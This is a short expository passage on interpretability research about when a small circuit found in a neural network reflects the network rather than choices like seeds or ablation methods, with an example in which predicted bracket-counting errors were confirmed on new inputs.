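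If a circuit's main components stay the same across random seeds, reasonable ablation methods and new prompts, its small size probably reflects the network itself. If they change with one of these choices, the size reflects that choice more than the network. A circuit that is small only at 60% faithfulness is evidence that a few components produce the strongest effects, but not that they do everything the behaviour requires.

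The most convincing evidence is a correct prediction about new inputs. Gao and colleagues found that their model determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment would raise it. Both led to the expected errors, and long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.
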